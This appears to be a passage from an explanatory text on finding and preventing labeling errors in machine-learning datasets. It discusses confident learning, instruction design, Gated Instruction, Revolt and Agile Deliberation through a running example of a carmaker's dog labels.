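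Suppose a labeler accidentally marked a terrier "no dog", and the model gives that label a probability of 3%. The result is 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94, so the program flags the photograph. But if a toy is labeled "dog", a model trained on the carmaker's data might give that label a probability of 99%. The result is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the label looks like one of the most reliable in the collection.

Northcutt and colleagues used the method on the test sets of ten well-known collections of images, text and sound. They showed each flagged item, or a sample of them in two very large collections, to five workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers could choose the recorded label, the model's suggested label, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, it was counted as an error. The votes confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors, from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for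 sound clips. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the test sets are wrong.

This vote checks labels against other labelers' reading of the category, not against a requester's intention. That makes sense for public collections, which many people use for different purposes, but it would not help the carmaker. Even if the program flagged a stuffed toy, five new workers would probably confirm the label "dog", as most workers in the dog experiment did when they saw only the question.

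Northcutt and colleagues also studied the errors that the program had missed in ImageNet. Experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from each of its 1,000 categories, except for 66 categories with no flagged image. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. The program had flagged only 11% of all images, so weighting the two rates by the size of each group gives an overall error rate of 0.11 × 41.4% + 0.89 × 16.0% ≈ 19%. Northcutt and colleagues combined their figures slightly differently and got about 20%, compared with the 6% they had found by checking only flagged images.

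The higher estimate depends on a broad definition of error. In more than half of the errors in unflagged images, both the recorded label and the model's suggestion applied, so the recorded label was incomplete but not false. The experts averaged 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers, partly because the experts looked up unfamiliar categories.

A more powerful model may be worse at detecting a shared misunderstanding, because it can learn the labelers' consistent errors more closely. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet pictures for which workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Part of this reversal may have occurred because ResNet-50 suggested every corrected label before workers confirmed it, which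 favors models that resemble ResNet-50. On the full corrected test set, the ranking hardly changed.

### Longer instructions and example pictures

A requester who has found a misunderstanding can add the missing case to the instructions. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* tested whether more text or added pictures improved labels. In the study, 156 professionals from four companies and 708 Mechanical Turk workers outlined surgical instruments in 234 images from operations. Each person saw only one version of the instructions. An outline that missed an instrument completely counted as a severe error. The table gives the median change across the five groups of annotators.

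| Instructions | Length | Change in severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | |
| Extended text, with counterexamples and uncommon cases | 10 slides, 446 words | +0.4% compared with minimal text |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | −33.9% compared with extended text |

Professional annotators had said in a survey that comprehensive text would help them, but the extra text made no clear difference. The version with pictures reduced severe errors in all five groups, by 14% to 52%. The improvement came mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor light or crossing instruments. When annotators found an instrument, the pictures did not make their outlines significantly more accurate.

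The pictures may not account for all of the improvement, because the version that contained them also had more than twice as many words as the extended text and covered additional rare cases. The companies received the three versions in the same order, at least ten days apart, so something else could have changed in the meantime. The experiment used only one collection. Annotators can also miss an instrument because they are rushing, not only because they misunderstand the task.

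In the dog experiment, by contrast, short written tags helped more than pictures. The tasks differ in what labelers need to learn. Workers can recognize a bronze dog without help, and a few words are enough to explain whether it counts. It is harder to describe how an instrument looks when it is blurred or partly hidden.

The choice of labelers affected severe errors more than the instructions did. With other factors equal, the odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for professionals as for crowd workers, and 0.37 times as high with instructions that included pictures as with minimal text. Professionals may still misunderstand a client, but they are less likely to overlook what the instructions cover.

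### Training labelers before they start

Even good instructions don't help if labelers skim them. Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, designed a procedure that makes labelers show that they have understood. Their workers read sentences and marked relations between a person and a place, such as where somebody was born or lived. As with TACRED, the guidelines ruled out plausible inferences, such as that people live where they work. The procedure, called Gated Instruction, has three parts:

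1. Workers go through a tutorial with practice sentences. They see an explanation after each mistake and can't continue until they have corrected it.
2. They answer five questions to which the requester knows the answers. Anyone who fails most of them has to leave.
3. They label the actual data in batches of 20, with more known questions hidden in some batches. Anyone whose accuracy on the last ten of these falls below 80% has to leave.

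Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on 10,000 sentences that another team had already sent to crowd workers. That team had also used hidden questions and had taken a majority vote of five workers for each sentence. To compare the results, Liu and colleagues labeled 200 random examples themselves. Precision rose from 50% for the earlier labels to 77% for the new ones, and recall rose from 70% to 78%.

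They then trained a model on 700,000 sentences that a program had labeled by looking up facts in a database. This labeling method produces many errors, since a sentence can mention Nicolas Sarkozy and Paris without saying that he was born there. The next table shows how crowd labels changed the model's F1 score.

| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| 700,000 automatically labeled sentences | 40 |
| The same, plus 10,000 sentences with the earlier crowd labels | 43 |
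| The same, plus those 10,000 sentences labeled with Gated Instruction | 47 |
| The same, plus 20,000 random sentences labeled with Gated Instruction | 60 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because only the labels differ. The new labels more than doubled the gain, from 3 points to 7. The last row uses different sentences and adds a fifth relation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

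The experiment doesn't show how much the tutorial contributed, because Liu and colleagues also changed the screening and limited the training data to sentences on which two workers agreed. Still, the earlier team's five votes per sentence did not make up for less accurate workers. In a separate test with a fixed budget, a single label per sentence from trained workers was more useful than majority votes on fewer sentences. Workers earned $6 for 200 sentences, or 3 cents per sentence.

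Gated Instruction can only correct misunderstandings that the requester knows about. Liu and colleagues chose their known questions after examining workers' mistakes in a preliminary experiment. If the carmaker's tutorial contained only terriers and airplanes, every labeler would pass it and then mark toys as dogs.

A bad answer key could even reinforce a misunderstanding. Liu and colleagues mention that long projects may need new test questions, and that requesters could take the answers from workers' earlier labels. At the carmaker, the key would then list "dog" as the correct answer for a toy, and the procedure would exclude any labeler who had understood the task.

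### Drawing the boundary after the labeling

The carmaker could also avoid deciding about toys in advance. Revolt, a system by Chang and colleagues, lets labelers work without detailed guidelines and uses their disagreements to find unclear cases. Labelers explain their answers, and the system groups related unclear cases, such as toy dogs. The requester then chooses a label for each group.

The groups would also help the picture library that sent out the same photographs as the carmaker but wanted toys to count. The carmaker can mark the toy dogs "no dog" while the library marks them "dog", so both can use the same data. Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines but cost more than ordinary crowd labeling. They argue that reusing the groups for different boundaries offsets this cost. Versions in which workers collaborated were more accurate and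 cheaper than versions without collaboration.

Revolt depends on disagreement among labelers. Suppose three labelers, drawn at random, see each of the carmaker's 800 photographs of toys and statues. If 90% of labelers count these as dogs, the three will disagree about 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27% of the photographs, or 216 of them. If 99% do, they will disagree about only 24. That could be enough to alert the carmaker, but it would still have to find the other 776, which all three labelers called dogs. If all labelers count toys and statues as dogs, they will never disagree about these photographs.

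*Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) recommends dividing a concept into smaller ones from the start, much like the groups in structured labeling. In its example, someone who collects web pages about gardening gives botanical gardens their own label. If they later decide that botanical gardens don't belong, they change one setting instead of relabeling every page. The carmaker could similarly use the labels "living dog", "wolf or fox", "toy or statue" and "none of these". This can work even when labelers agree, but somebody has to think of the categories. If toys and statues share a label, the carmaker can't later make an exception for a statue lying in the road.

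Simard and colleagues propose this but don't test it in an experiment. It is also less suitable when labelers must do more than recognize what is there. In the study of dress codes and school meals, labels of separate features implied more violations than people found when they judged directly whether the rule was broken.

### Helping requesters decide what they want

All these methods assume that the requester can decide a case once somebody points it out, but requesters may begin with only a vague idea. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five professional content moderators and found that even they struggled to come up with images that tested the limits of their definitions. The researchers then built a system to help find such images.

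A user enters a concept such as "healthy food", and the system suggests narrower categories with pictures, which the user includes or excludes. In each later round, the system shows several images that raise the same question, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user labels them and can add comments. A language model then drafts new versions of the concept's definition, and the system keeps the one that best reproduces the user's labels so far. The labeler is an AI model that classifies images using this definition as its prompt.

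To find borderline images, the system asks a language model for search terms instead of choosing images about which the classifier is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give the reason that such models can be confident about images that people find ambiguous. The system sorts the search results into groups of similar images and shows the user the group m with the highest value of

μ̂(m) + β√(ln t / n(m)).

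Here μ̂(m) is how useful the group has been so far, for instance because the user corrected many of the classifier's answers. t is the current round number, n(m) is the number of times the user has seen the group, and β sets how strongly the system favors groups the user has seldom seen. The formula is designed to steer the user toward the classifier's mistakes, so the error rate on these images is a poor guide to the overall error rate.

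In the evaluation, nine people without professional moderation experience each defined two concepts in separate 90-minute sessions. The concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", meaning images that lure people with unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each participant used Agile Deliberation for one concept. For the other, they searched for images and edited the definition by hand. After about 45 minutes of work, they labeled 200 new images to test the classifier. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

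| Concept and method | Short description only | Description expanded automatically | Participant's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 48 | 53 | 59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 43 | 47 | 51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 48 | 50 | 58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 82 | 78 | 79 |

With Agile Deliberation, the participants' definitions scored 10 or 11 points higher than the short description. When a language model expanded the description without the participant's input, the score rose by only 2 to 5 points in the same groups. This suggests that the participants' answers contained information that the model couldn't supply on its own. Participants also reported less effort and stress than when they worked by hand, and all of them preferred the system. But they found it only slightly easier to write a comprehensive definition with it.

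The comparison between the system and working by hand is weaker. For healthy food, the short description scored 48 in one group and 82 in the other. The model, description and test images were the same and only the participants' labels differed, so the two groups must have meant different things by "healthy food". The group that worked by hand had a concept close to the model's, which left less room for improvement.

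With only nine participants, this difference could be due to chance. But the system may also have changed what participants wanted. They accepted far fewer images as healthy, perhaps because 45 minutes of work with borderline examples had made them stricter. The test can't show whether their final concept serves their purpose better than their original one, because it measures only how well the classifier matches the final one.

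A changing concept also affects the system's calculations, because the system compares each draft definition with labels from all rounds. If a user accepts creamy salads early on and later decides against them, the old labels, unless corrected, count against a definition that reflects the new view. The carmaker's audit has the same weakness. If the engineer changes their mind about statues after 60 photographs, they need to recheck those 60 before comparing their labels with the labelers'.

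A definition should also work for a labeler other than the one it was written with. Wang and colleagues gave the finished definitions to two models from another company. For "paid to play", handwritten definitions beat the short description by 15 and 12 points, and those from Agile Deliberation beat it by 6 and 10. For healthy food, Agile Deliberation's definitions gained 5 points with both models, while handwritten ones gained nothing with one and lost 5 points with the other. Agile Deliberation's advantage therefore doesn't always carry over to another model, and the study didn't test the definitions as instructions for people.

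### Requester time and unexpected cases

These methods reduce the requester's work but can't remove it. Checking 600 photographs would take about 11 hours at the 67 seconds per image that experts needed for ImageNet. A question about dogs should be much quicker to answer, but one about medical images or a content policy might not be. Mistakes found late also mean repeating work. In the typical company project that Simard and colleagues describe, the person who needs the model sends out perhaps 50,000 examples for labeling, discovers from the labels that the guidelines were wrong, and starts again. One round of writing guidelines, labeling, training and testing usually takes weeks.

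Cases that nobody expects are harder to deal with. Somebody has to think of each search term, tutorial question or category, and language models don't reliably supply the ones people miss. In interviews with Wang and colleagues, moderators said that the search terms models suggested often didn't cover the cropped, blurred and cluttered pictures that make real collections difficult. Labelers may notice cases the requester has missed, like the worker who submitted a Chihuahua as a "toy dog", but only if the requester asks them to look for unclear cases.

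A random sample can include cases nobody thought of, but it is impractical for finding rare ones. If wolves appear in one photograph in 10,000, the engineer would need to check about 30,000 photographs for a 95% chance of seeing one. So the carmaker may first learn about some disputed cases from drivers. If a driver reports that a car braked for a bronze dog, an engineer can search the training data for statues, see how the labelers marked them, and check whether the instructions mention them.
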